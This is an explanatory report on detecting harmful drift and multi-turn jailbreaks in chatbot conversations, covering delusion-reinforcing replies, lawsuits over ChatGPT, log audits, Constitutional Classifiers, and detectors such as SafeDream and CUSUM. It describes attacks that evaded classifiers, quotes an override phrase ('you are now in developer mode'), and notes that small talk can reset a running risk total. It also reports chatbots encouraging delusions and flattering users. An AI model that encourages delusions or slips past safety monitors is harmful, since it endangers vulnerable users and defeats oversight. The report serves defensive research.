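Independent tests support OpenAI's claim that its newer models are better. In the replays by Moore and colleagues, GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour 50.3% of the time, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a test in which researchers in New York and London invented a user with symptoms of psychosis. Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and the newer ChatGPT model tried to slow their escalation.

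GPT-5.4 did better, but its delusional behaviour still became more common as Moore and colleagues gave it more of the earlier conversation. Their replays can't show whether OpenAI's safety summaries work, because OpenAI released the model before it announced the summaries and the replays included no memory system.

The replays may also understate how badly the live product behaved. Delusional behaviour appeared in 86.2% of the chatbots' original replies, about two-thirds of which came from GPT-4o, and in 50.3% of GPT-4o's replies in the replays. Moore and colleagues expected some drop because they had deliberately picked conversations that went wrong, but they suspect that ChatGPT's standing instructions or its memory of other chats contributed too. A team that tests only the bare model could miss drift caused by the rest of its product.

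The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT's memory feature, which was on by default, reinforced whatever personal information users shared and drew them further into using ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reported in June that several states had subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety. OpenAI said that it would respond "constructively" and that it already had protective measures.

Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits in October. In one, a family alleges that over three months of philosophical conversations, ChatGPT led a healthy 15-year-old to believe that life was suffering and death was freedom, and that he then died by suicide. The other two plaintiffs allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT caused psychosis. The courts have yet to test these claims. If the family's account is accurate, a filter would have had very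 little to flag in the boy's early messages about philosophy.

### Auditing a product's own logs

Adler's figures include no comparison with harmless conversations. A company with its own logs can add one and repeat his analysis on a larger scale.

The first decision is which conversations to read. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Even in this group, the median conversation had only 14 messages. A simple random sample would therefore consist mostly of short chats, so the auditor should sample each length separately. Suppose the school's kiosk has logged 10,000 conversations, and the auditor reads 100 of each length (all numbers invented):

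| Messages | Conversations | Read | With harmful replies | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 9,000 | 100 | 1 | 90 |
| 20 to 99 | 900 | 100 | 4 | 36 |
| 100 or more | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 |

A random sample of 300 would have included only about three of the longest conversations. The estimated total is 146, or 1.5% of all conversations, but it is very rough because a single short conversation accounts for 90 of them. The 20% rate among the longest conversations is much more reliable because the auditor read all of those. If the product remembers users, the auditor should also group conversations by user, since the harm may develop over several chats.

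Next, a language model can score every message. In the chat-log study, the model read each message with the three before it and rated from 0 to 10 how well it fitted each of 28 descriptions, some for users and some for chatbots. The auditor should score both sides because warning signs may appear on only one. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of theirs. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025), a small study of 30 artificial dialogues, also found that warning signs could appear in either prompts or responses, sometimes as early as the first prompt.

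The auditor can plot the scores by turn to see whether replies get worse, but a simple average across conversations can mislead because some conversations end sooner than others. Suppose 90 conversations end after 10 turns and their replies always score 0.1, while 10 conversations run for 60 turns and always score 0.4. The average jumps from 0.13 to 0.4 after turn 10, even though the scores within each conversation stay the same. The auditor can avoid this by plotting only conversations that reach turn 60 and comparing each with its own first ten turns.

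In the chat-log study, conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest as after other messages. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who talk for longer may invite them. A rise in harmful responses over a conversation is similarly ambiguous, because the user may have changed and the model may simply be responding to harder messages. The auditor can check whether the earlier conversation is responsible by running a paired test on a late message.

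People then need to read the stretches that the scoring model flagged. Two of the researchers in the chat-log study checked every message that their scoring model had labelled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal labels but only 82 of the 133 violent ones. The auditor should also read a random sample of unflagged replies to estimate how many harmful ones the model missed. If the model leaves 4,700 replies unflagged and 2 in a sample of 100 are harmful, it has missed roughly 94.

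For each harmful conversation, the auditor should record whether the product's guardrail flagged it, whether anyone looked at the flag, and whether anyone acted on it. In the 20 long conversations at the kiosk, the guardrail might have flagged six, and staff might have acted on one. The guardrail would then have missed 14, which is a serious gap. But if staff still acted on only one flag in six, even a perfect detector would raise the number of pupils helped only from one to about three.

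All of this reading risks exposing the identities of the people in the logs. For their replay test, Moore and colleagues used software to find and replace names and other identifying details, and then eight team members looked for anything it had missed. They limited the main test to stretches of up to 20 messages, and didn't release the longer ones, because they couldn't reliably remove these details from much longer conversations. Any audit for drift has the same problem, because judging drift may require reading hundreds of messages, and each additional message can reveal who wrote them.

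The school can reduce the risk by running the scoring model on its own systems and showing reviewers only the flagged stretch, unless they need more of the conversation to judge it. It should also set a date for deleting the copies. But if the logs were completely anonymous, a reviewer might find a pupil who needs help that day and no one could identify them. One person outside the review team, such as the school's safeguarding lead, should therefore be able to match a conversation to a pupil, and reviewers should know before they start when to contact that person.

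## Detectors that read the whole conversation

If a guardrail misses harmful conversations because it reads one message at a time, the most direct remedy is to have it read the whole conversation. This can work very well against jailbreaks. It is much harder to judge how well it works against unsteered drift, because almost all of the evidence comes from conversations in which someone was trying to get forbidden help.

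### Judging each reply together with its prompt

Anthropic protects some of its Claude models with Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with, and Anthropic uses it to generate artificial training examples. In the previous version, one classifier read the user's prompt and another read the model's reply without the prompt.

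*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past this pair. In one, the attacker scatters a forbidden request through a long, harmless-looking text and has the model reassemble it. In the other, the model disguises its answer so that it looks innocent to anyone who hasn't read the prompt.

The team replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier". It checks the prompt alone, then checks the reply every few tokens as the model writes, together with everything that came before. If the score crosses the threshold, the system stops the reply. Rereading the whole text at every check would be slow, so the classifier stores its work on the text it has already read and processes only the new tokens.

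The exchange classifier needed no special training. The team took the kind of classifier it already used for prompts and gave it the replies as well. Other developers may also be able to improve a guardrail just by changing its input.

To compare the two systems, the team paid outsiders to look for a single method that would extract detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old pair, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier.

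That is about half the rate, but the counts are small. If both systems were equally strong, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The team's two later systems also read prompt and reply together, and including them makes the evidence stronger. The three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. This calculation is rough because the team changed the rewards and half the questions along the way.

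All of these systems target the misuse of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so their results are no evidence about moral or emotional drift. There is reason to expect that reading the whole conversation would help less with drift. When a model disguises its answer, a detector can use the prompt to decode it. The earlier stories may explain why the school's kiosk told a pupil that it may be safer to stop expecting help, but they don't make the meaning of that sentence any clearer.

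### A cheap first stage

The exchange classifier used 50% more computing power than the pair it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation with a cascade, in which a small classifier passes the exchanges it flags to a larger one. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement internally. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying anyone, because an alarm triggers a second check instead of a refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to escalating a request to a manager.

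If the small classifier costs *c₁* per exchange, the large one costs *c₂*, and the small one passes on a share *e* of the traffic, the average cost is

*c₁* + *e* *c₂*.

In the team's first cascade, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. The cascade therefore used 43% (33% + 10%) of the compute needed to run the large classifier on all traffic. The small classifier accounts for 77% of the cascade's compute, so the best way to reduce the total further is to make that classifier more efficient.

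The first stage of the final system reuses the model's own internal activity, so it needs almost no extra compute. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage.

| System | Computing cost, old pair = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
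| First cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Part of that saving came from updating the large classifier, which cut compute by a factor of three before the team added a first stage to create the cascade.

The team found that the final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 over a month. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the first generation, which refused 0.38%. But the team's rebuilt version of the old pair refused only 0.073%, and the drop from that is about a third. The 0.05% includes any correct refusals, so the false alarm rate could be lower.

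In a cascade, the second stage never receives what the first stage fails to flag, a weakness that matters a lot for drift. The true-positive rate of the whole system is the share of harmful cases that the first stage flags, multiplied by the share of those that the second stage catches. In the audit of counselling transcripts described earlier, OpenAI's moderation service caught 9% of harmful responses. If a school used that service as its first stage at the same settings, the whole system would still catch only 9%, even with a perfect second stage. Lowering the first stage's threshold would help only if the service scored harmful advice higher than ordinary advice.

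*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) applies the two-stage idea to conversations about mental health. A light classifier reads each user message along with all the earlier turns and labels it as safe, self-harm or harm to others. A reasoning step then checks the flagged messages. If it confirms the risk, the system gives the chat model clinical guidance for its reply. Such a reply suits a distressed user much better than a stock refusal. But the first stage looks for only two kinds of danger, so it would probably miss a pupil who is getting bad advice about being bullied.

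### Reading messages first, then their order

Checking long conversations takes a lot of computation because most language models compare every token with every other token. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons.

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that avoids most of these comparisons by working at two levels. A model with 278 million parameters first reads each message separately and produces a list of numbers that summarises it, plus another list for each token. A smaller network then reads the summaries in order, with labels for each message's position and author. It can also use the lists for individual tokens, in case a single phrase matters.

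The detector reads up to 24 messages of 256 tokens, or 6,144 tokens. Comparing all the tokens with each other takes 6,144², or about 37.7 million, comparisons in each layer. Reading the messages separately takes 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million, and the second network adds roughly 0.15 million when it looks back at the tokens. Together these are less than a twentieth of the 37.7 million, although Hu and colleagues don't report how much time this saves in practice.

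The test set had 14,038 conversations, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks. The detector caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks and flagged 2.8% of the harmless conversations, while Claude Opus 4.7 caught 78.3% and flagged 5.8%. With a simple average of the message summaries in place of the second network, the detector caught only 75.6% and flagged 4.6%. An average gives every message the same weight, so a few important messages have little effect on the result. A drift detector that averages messages this way should have the same problem.

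The comparison with Claude favors the new detector, which was trained on 98,626 labelled conversations, about half of them jailbreaks. Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that overlapped with the training set, but about 55% of the test jailbreaks were artificial ones made for the study, and these mostly used strategies that also appear in the training data. An attacker with a new strategy might evade the detector considerably more often.

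For a product like the kiosk, the design has more basic limits:

- Hu and colleagues count each message as a turn, so their 24 turns are only 12 exchanges between a pupil and the kiosk. On turn 30, the detector would ignore roughly the first 18.
- It cuts every message off after 256 tokens, so it would miss the end of a long story.
- It leaves out the model's latest reply, which is where bad advice would appear.
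- Its training labels count a conversation as harmful only if somebody manipulated the model. If a pupil honestly describes a bad month and gets terrible advice, the correct label under this scheme is "safe".

A developer could change the labels and retrain the detector, but few schools have thousands of examples of bleak advice to train it on. The paper also describes an early-warning mode that recalculates the score after each message, but doesn't report how early it flags a harmful conversation.

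### Giving the transcript to an existing guard model

A developer who can't train a detector can send full transcripts to an existing guard model. Mishra and colleagues tried this with 750 harmful and 222 harmless conversations. All had three user messages, so a model couldn't use length to tell the harmful conversations from the harmless ones.

The gap between Qwen3Guard's AUROC of 0.997 and the small Llama Guard 3-1B's 0.695 is much too large to be due to chance. On the team's artificial test conversations, the two models had scored almost the same, at 0.992 and 0.996, so a buyer who tested them only on those could easily have chosen the wrong one. A much smaller scorer built by the team, which combines signals from turn to turn, reached 0.929.

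Mishra and colleagues describe the harmful conversations as human-written, but GPT-4 generated most of the text. In *CoSafe*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 expand single harmful prompts into three-turn dialogues. Each dialogue ends with the harmful question, which refers back to something earlier. In one example, the user discusses schizophrenia and then asks for insults for "a person with this condition". A guard model has to read the earlier turns to know whom the user wants to insult, but it doesn't have to notice a gradual change, because the conversation doesn't contain one. Qwen3Guard's excellent score is therefore good evidence that it can follow such references but weak evidence that it can detect drift.

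Mishra and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of 100% for both guard models at the threshold where each catches 90% of harmful conversations. For Qwen3Guard, this contradicts the reported AUROC of 0.997. If every harmless conversation scored at or above that threshold, at least a tenth of the harmful ones could at best tie with them, and the AUROC could not exceed 0.95. At least one of the two numbers must be wrong, so a team that wants to use Qwen3Guard should measure its false-positive rate on the team's own conversations.

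*MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about emotional conversations. It trains classifiers to assess each user message in light of the whole conversation before it. Psychologists helped write the harm policy, which separates immediate risk from ordinary therapeutic talk. The policy treats saying "I'm drowning in work" or describing an old trauma as safe, but not expressing hopelessness about the future and hinting at suicide.

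Psychologists played patients in conversations with a chatbot, and other psychologists labelled the patients' 1,134 messages. The best classifier scored an AUROC of 0.982. Only about 42 of the messages were unsafe, so a few mistakes could change this score noticeably. Still, the result shows that a fairly small classifier can identify dangerous messages in emotional conversations if its policy and training fit the setting.

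MindGuard wouldn't catch the kiosk's failure, though, because it doesn't evaluate the chatbot's replies. It would probably label the bullied pupil's messages as safe, which would be correct.

### Accuracy against delay, price and privacy

GPT-4o-mini, a general model that read the full transcript, was the most accurate detector in Mishra and colleagues' main tests and separated their artificial conversations perfectly. It took one to three seconds and cost about $0.0003 per conversation. Llama Guard 3-1B took 84 milliseconds for an eight-turn conversation. The paper reports about 1.2 seconds for Qwen3Guard, although its timing table has no entry for that model.

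Mishra and colleagues argue that the price, delay and loss of privacy rule out using a judge like GPT-4o-mini even at moderate scale. The price is the weakest part of this argument, since judging a million conversations would cost about $300.

Checking a conversation after every turn costs more, because the judge reads the early turns again and again. If each of *n* turns has *k* tokens, it reads

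*k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens in total. For 30 turns of 200 tokens, that is 93,000 tokens, compared with 6,000 for a single check at the end. At $0.15 per million tokens, the price Mishra and colleagues give for text sent to GPT-4o-mini, 10,000 such conversations would cost about $140 instead of $9. A school could afford this easily. A company with hundreds of millions of users would want a cascade, or at least a way to store the work on earlier turns.

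Shortening the text is another way to save money. *Defensive M2S* trains guard models on conversations compressed into a single short message. Its best version caught 93.8% of attacks in a multi-turn jailbreak test while processing 173 tokens per conversation instead of 3,231. A cut that large must remove most of the conversation, which may not matter if a few requests reveal the attack, but detecting drift requires tracking how the model's replies have changed.

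How much delay is acceptable depends on what the alarm does. If the kiosk holds each reply until the judge has checked it, the pupil notices every extra second. If the alarm only changes the next reply or alerts a member of staff, the judge can work while the pupil is reading, but the first bad reply gets through. That would be unacceptable for weapons instructions but may be reasonable for advice that slowly becomes bleaker. Checking each reply as the model writes it is a compromise, though the pupil may still see the start of a bad reply before the system cuts it off.

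For a school, privacy is a more serious problem than price. A judge that reads the whole conversation also reads what the pupil said on the first day, even if it has nothing to do with today's message. If an outside company runs the judge, the company receives all of this. A school can avoid that by running an open guard model on its own computers. The school probably has few enough conversations to skip the lightweight first stage and use a stronger model, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, on every reply.

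### Harms that the policy doesn't name

Giving a classifier more text doesn't change what it looks for, so the team still has to foresee the harm and name it in the policy. Drift can be hard to foresee. A school might add "discourages the user from seeking help" to its policy without anticipating the "hidden networks" that turned up in educational advice in the BreakingBad experiments.

A more general rule for the judge could be to flag advice that is clearly worse than what the model gave earlier in the same conversation. This would cover harms that nobody had listed, and only a judge that reads the whole conversation could apply it. The rule is sensible to try, but the tests above don't show how well it would work. People's circumstances also change during a conversation, so different advice isn't necessarily worse.

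The rule also needs a good early reply for comparison. If the product loads a stored profile or documents before the first message, the model may already have shifted. The product could also answer the same request without the added material and compare the two answers, but it would then have to generate two replies each time. The judge would also have to decide whether the material had made the answer worse or just more relevant.

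Even with a good policy, the judge is usually a language model that reads the same stories as the model it checks. The experiments with Wikipedia passages showed that neutral text can also sway its verdict. The conversations in this section's tests were mostly short. They averaged 9.3 messages in Hu and colleagues' test and about 17 user messages in Farinhas and colleagues' test, while people who reported psychological harm from chatbots sometimes had conversations of several hundred messages. A team can test its judge at that length by placing the same harmful reply after 10, 100 and 300 messages and comparing the scores.

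## Detectors that add up weak signals across turns

A judge that rereads the whole conversation can detect a run of slightly worrying turns, none of which reaches the threshold by itself, but this takes more computation and reduces privacy. A detector can limit both problems by scoring each turn separately and adding up how far the scores have been above normal, so that it stores only one number between turns.

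### The cumulative sum test

The standard method is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control. A machine slightly out of adjustment may never make an obviously bad part, but its small errors are all in the same direction, so their sum grows.

For a conversation, the test needs a risk score *r*ₜ between 0 and 1 for each turn *t*. It converts the score to log-odds,

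Λₜ = ln[*r*ₜ / (1 − *r*ₜ)],

subtracts κ, the log-odds of a normal turn, and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero:

*G*ₜ = max(0, *G*ₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ), starting from *G*₀ = 0.

The detector raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit *A*. In this invented example, a normal turn has a risk of 0.10, so κ is −2.20, and the limit is 4:

| Turn | Risk | Log-odds | Log-odds minus normal | Running total |
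|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −2.94 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | −1.73 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −1.10 | 1.10 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 0.30 | −0.85 | 1.35 | 2.91 |
| 5 | 0.35 | −0.62 | 1.58 | 4.49 |
| 6 | 0.40 | −0.41 | 1.79 | 6.28 |

The alarm comes on turn 5, although no turn scored above 0.5.

Log-odds make the sum easy to interpret. A risk of 0.30 means odds of 3 to 7, about 3.9 times the normal odds of 1 to 9. Adding the logarithms of these ratios is the same as multiplying the ratios, so a limit of 4 means the combined ratio must reach *e*⁴, or about 55. The combined ratio is 18 after turn 4 and 89 after turn 5.

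The floor at zero stops a long quiet stretch from hiding a later problem. Without it, 20 turns at 0.05 would bring the total down to −14.9, and the rise in the table would lift it only to −8.7. The test still catches blatant cases, since a single turn with a risk of about 0.86 reaches the limit.

But one very low score can cancel the evidence from earlier turns. If the pupil at the kiosk mentions football after turn 4 and that turn scores 0.005, it subtracts 3.1 and the total drops from 2.91 to zero. An attacker could do this on purpose by making harmless small talk between steps. Capping how much one turn can subtract would help, though it would also cause more false alarms.

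If the normal level κ is exactly the average log-odds for harmless turns, the total drifts upwards in long conversations, because the floor cuts off some of the decreases that would otherwise cancel out the increases. If harmless log-odds vary independently around their average with a standard deviation of 1, the total will typically be around 14 after 300 turns, far above the limit of 4. Subtracting somewhat more than the average prevents this.

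The test also depends on the quality of the scores. *THRD* (2026) describes a defence against multi-turn jailbreaks that rates each request from 1 to 5 and combines the ratings over time. If the ratings are too sensitive, the system refuses harmless requests later on, and if they aren't sensitive enough, it misses the early signs of an attack. Ovalle and colleagues found that the probabilities from prompted reasoning models cluster near 0 or 1. This is a particular problem because a single mistaken 0.99 adds 6.8 to the total, which is enough to trigger an alarm.

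A team with labelled conversations can avoid this by counting how often each rating occurs in each kind of conversation. Suppose a rating of 4 occurs on 12% of turns in harmful conversations and 3% of turns in harmless ones. Each 4 then adds ln(12/3), or 1.39, to the total. A rating that is more common in harmless conversations subtracts from it. With these values in place of Λₜ − κ, the total tends to fall in harmless conversations instead of drifting upwards.

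### The detector needs something to add up

Averaging the scores doesn't add up weak signals across turns. Corll (2026) proves in *Peak + Accumulation* that a weighted average can never exceed the highest score of any turn. A conversation that scores 0.5 on every turn averages 0.5 whether it lasts one turn or twenty.

Corll's alternative searches each user message for suspicious phrases, such as "you are now in developer mode". It takes the highest score of any turn and adds as much as 0.45, depending on the share of turns that contain such a phrase. It adds more points for several kinds of phrase, rising scores or repeated requests. Four turns that each score 0.5 get a total of 0.95, which is above the threshold of 0.7. The formula caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless conversations. However, Corll assembled nearly all of the attacks from the kinds of sentences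 that the search looks for.

The formula uses the share of suspicious turns, so twenty suspicious turns in a row score no higher than four in a row would, and harmless turns lower the score. Of the 54 attacks it missed, 15 opened with harmless turns.

A bigger limitation is that the formula caught none of the multi-turn attacks in SafeMTData, which are written in deliberately innocent language. No message contained a suspicious phrase, so every turn scored zero, and combining the scores differently would not have raised an alarm.

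### SafeDream

The detector in *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) caught 89.7% of the attacks in its test on SafeMTData. It uses CUSUM, but gets its risk scores from inside the model it protects, Qwen2.5-7B.

On each turn, SafeDream reads the model's hidden state for the conversation up to the latest user message. The hidden state is a list of 3,584 numbers that represents the text at one of the model's layers. The team chose layer 19 because it has the strongest link to refusing harmful requests. SafeDream measures the hidden state along five directions associated with refusal and extracts 64 more numbers that it has learned are useful. A small network turns these 69 numbers into a risk score.

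To train that network, the team ran three classifiers on each of the model's replies and labeled the reply with the share of classifiers that flagged it as harmful. The score therefore predicts, before the model replies, whether the reply will be harmful.

If the running total reaches the limit, SafeDream raises an alarm immediately. If the total is high but still below the limit, SafeDream simulates what could happen next. A second small network predicts how the 69 numbers would change after another user message. SafeDream draws random messages from attacks in its training data and plays out eight possible futures of three turns each, then does the same with messages from harmless conversations. It generates no text, so this takes less than a tenth of a second. The running total continues in each future, and SafeDream computes

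*V* = average total after attack messages − average total after harmless messages.

In the earlier example, the total is 2.91 on turn 4. If it rises to 9 on average in the attack futures and falls to 1 in the harmless ones, *V* is 8. With a threshold of 5 for *V*, the detector would raise the alarm on turn 4 instead of turn 5.

*V* measures how easily an attacker could get a harmful reply from this point, not whether the user is an attacker. The comparison with harmless futures still reduces false positives. When the team simulated only attacks, the rate on its main test set rose from 7.9% to 25.6%.

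Yan and colleagues proposed detection lead as a measure, and SafeDream does well on it. The table compares SafeDream's detection lead with those of five guardrails and of TARS, which retrains the model itself to resist attacks.

| Test set | SafeDream's AUROC | SafeDream's false-positive rate | SafeDream's lead | Guardrails' leads | TARS's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 0.908 | 7.9% | 1.11 | −0.59 to −0.07 | 0.38 |
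| SafeDialBench | 0.912 | 6.6% | 1.20 | −0.89 to −0.18 | 0.55 |
| SafeMTData | 0.915 | 8.0% | 1.06 | −0.68 to −0.35 | 0.31 |

The comparison with the guardrails isn't fair, because they judged each turn on its own, while SafeDream's hidden state reflects the whole conversation. The gap shows that history is useful, but not that adding up scores is a good way to use it. A guard model that reads the full transcript would be a better comparison, but the team didn't test one.

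The leads depend heavily on what counts as a harmful reply. Yan and colleagues require two of the three classifiers to agree, which gives SafeDream a lead of 1.11 turns on XGuard-Train. If all three have to agree, the lead rises to 1.54. If one is enough, it drops to −1.53, so a team that uses this strictest definition of harm would, on average, get its alarm too late. SafeDream still beat the alternatives under every definition. The paper also doesn't explain how the average leads account for attacks that a detector never flags. SafeDream missed 11% of attacks on XGuard-Train, and the guardrails missed 27% to 48%.

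The running total helps SafeDream less than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. Without it, SafeDream's lead on XGuard-Train rose from 1.11 to 1.49 turns, and it caught 93.8% of attacks instead of 88.7%. But the false-positive rate also rose, from 7.9% to 13.8%. So the running total mainly reduces false alarms, but it also delays detection and causes more missed attacks. A stricter threshold on the single-turn scores might have done the same.

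The early warnings come mostly from the simulation. Removing it cut the lead to 0.53 turns. It also raised the false-positive rate to 10.2%, which is strange, because under the team's alarm rule the simulation can only add alarms. Removing it probably changed the risk scores, since the team also uses simulated futures to train the network that produces the scores.

Yan and colleagues justify CUSUM with a proof that it detects changes as quickly as possible for a given false-alarm rate. The classic proof assumes that the scores are independent, but SafeDream's aren't. The hidden state on turn 5 also reflects turns 1 to 4, so the total counts some of the same evidence repeatedly. The detector can still be useful, but its alarm limit has to be set by testing rather than derived from theory.

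SafeDream also needs access to the model's hidden states, which companies that sell access to models online rarely provide. The team tested it on only one model, and anyone using it on another would have to find the refusal directions again.

### Three signals from the transcript

Mishra and colleagues built a detector that needs only the text. Their Conversational Risk Accumulation framework follows three signals.

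The first is distance from the opening topic. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If **e**₀ is the list for the user's original purpose and **e**ₜ is the list for a summary of the conversation at turn *t*, the distance is

*S*₁(*t*) = 1 − (**e**₀ · **e**ₜ) / (‖**e**₀‖ ‖**e**ₜ‖).

It is 0 when the two lists point the same way and can reach 2 when they point in opposite directions.

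The next signal is accumulated disclosures. The detector records what the model has revealed about each person, organisation or place *k*. Every detail has a weight from 0.05 for public facts to 0.35 for restricted ones. If *w*ₖ is the total weight revealed so far, *m*ₖ the most that could be revealed, and *a*ₖ the share of possible details already out, then

*S*₂(*t*) = Σ *w*ₖ *a*ₖ² / Σ *m*ₖ.

The square makes the last few details count most. Suppose someone's name and employer have weights of 0.05 each, their role 0.10, their location and schedule 0.20 each, and their contact details 0.35. The signal is 0.01 once the model has revealed the name and employer, 0.44 when only the contact details are missing, and 1 when the model has revealed everything.

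The last signal is falling refusals. The detector marks each reply 1 if it refuses or hedges and 0 if it doesn't, then fits a straight line through the latest marks, six by default:

*S*₃(*t*) = −(slope of the line).

Three refusals followed by three compliant replies give 0.26. A model that always refuses and one that never refuses both give 0. At one point the paper uses 1 for compliance, but the formula works only if 1 means refusal.

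The simplest way to combine the signals is a weighted sum,

0.35 × *S*₁/2 + 0.45 × *S*₂ + 0.20 × σ(*k* *S*₃),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and *k* sets how sharply it does so. A conversation's score is the highest value that this sum reaches.

The team tested the sum on 240 artificial conversations with eight user messages each. The attacks split a forbidden request into pieces, wore down the model's refusals, or collected details about a person. The table gives the AUROC for each type and for all three together.

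| Method | Split requests | Worn-down refusals | Collected details | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.159 | 0.598 |
| Sum without topic distance | 0.909 | 1.000 | 0.678 | 0.672 |
| Sum without disclosures | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.629 |
| Sum without refusals | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.159 | 0.598 |
| Recurrent network | 0.959 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |

The weighted sum does very well on two types of attack, but on the third it usually scores the harmless conversations higher than the attacks. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to the disclosure signal. The harmless conversations of this type are about historical figures such as Marie Curie, so the replies contain many names and places. The attacks concern invented people, whose names the software often fails to recognise.

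Their own results suggest that topic distance was the main problem. Removing the disclosure signal made the ranking worse, while removing topic distance raised the AUROC from 0.159 to 0.678. Someone collecting details about one person may stay closer to the opening topic than someone chatting about Marie Curie's life.

The refusal signal made no difference in this test. It relies on keywords, and it matched Llama Guard 3's verdicts on only 11.5% of 200 samples.

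Better weights improve detection, but not enough. On a larger test with five types of attack, the best weights the team found scored 0.784, with 95% of the weight on refusals and none on topic distance. Fixed weights also can't count a change of topic more heavily when disclosures are rising too.

### A small network that combines the signals

The team therefore trained a recurrent network, which reads the turns in order and keeps a memory. On each turn it receives eight numbers, **x**ₜ:

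- the three signals;
- the length of the reply and the turn number;
- the number of newly mentioned people, organisations and places;
- the probability that the reply is a refusal;
- the score from an existing turn-level guardrail.

The network combines these numbers with its memory of the earlier turns, **h**ₜ₋₁, and produces a new memory and a risk:

**h**ₜ = GRU(**x**ₜ, **h**ₜ₋₁), *p*ₜ = σ(**w** · **h**ₜ + *b*).

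A gated recurrent unit (GRU) has gates, which are values between 0 and 1 that control how much of its old memory it replaces. The network has two GRU layers with 128 memory values each, so it is far smaller than a guard model.

In training, every turn of a harmful conversation counted as harmful, with more weight on later turns. The team also penalised the network if its memory revealed how long the conversation was, so that it couldn't use length as a shortcut.

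At a threshold set to catch about 90% of attacks, the network flagged 0.8% of harmless conversations. But much of this success came from recognising the test's wording. GPT-4o-mini reworded the conversation templates, and the team trained and tested a new network on the results. The AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.829, and the false-positive rate rose to 42.5%. A version trained to keep the attack type out of its memory had an AUROC that held steady at 0.919, with a false-positive rate of 17.5% on the reworded conversations.

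The network also has trouble with new kinds of attack. For each of the three types, the team trained it on the other two and tested it on the one left out. It ranked the worn-down refusals perfectly, but scored 0.447 on split requests and 0.000 on collected details, where the ranking was completely reversed. It still ranked the CoSafe conversations from the previous section well, but caught only 21% of the harmful ones when it used the threshold from the artificial data.

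The main argument for this design over a guard model that reads the full transcript is speed, but the advantage is smaller than the network's running time of 0.2 milliseconds per conversation suggests. Computing the three signals takes 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn conversation, almost as long as Llama Guard 3 needs for the whole transcript. In a 128-turn conversation, it takes 1.7 seconds per turn because the software recalculates the signals from the beginning each time.

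### When nobody is attacking

In the example of the pupil at the school's kiosk, all three of these detectors' signals stay flat while the advice gets bleaker. The topic stays the same because the pupil keeps talking about bullying. The kiosk reveals no one's private details, and its refusal rate can't fall because it has never refused anything. A running total of the risk in the pupil's messages also stays flat, because the pupil never asks for anything harmful.

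A four-week study suggests that this can happen with real users. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed weekly conversations between 110 people and GPT-4.1, which remembered earlier sessions. A language model sorted the users' messages into five categories, such as distress about their own feelings or requests for help, and GPT-4.1's replies into seven.

When users expressed distress about their own feelings, the estimated probability that GPT-4.1 would ask a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week. Replies that set a boundary, pushed back or referred the user elsewhere became more common, by about 4 points a week. The mix of user messages did not detectably change. A detector that adds up scores across turns could therefore have found the change by scoring the replies, but not by scoring these categories of user message.

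Fewer questions aren't necessarily harmful, since a model with last week's conversation in memory needs less new information. Users may also have disclosed more within the same category. So the study shows that replies can shift while users' messages look much the same, but it doesn't show that the shift hurt anyone. It also shows why a product with memory should carry the running total from one session to the next, since a slow change may never reach the limit if the total resets every week.

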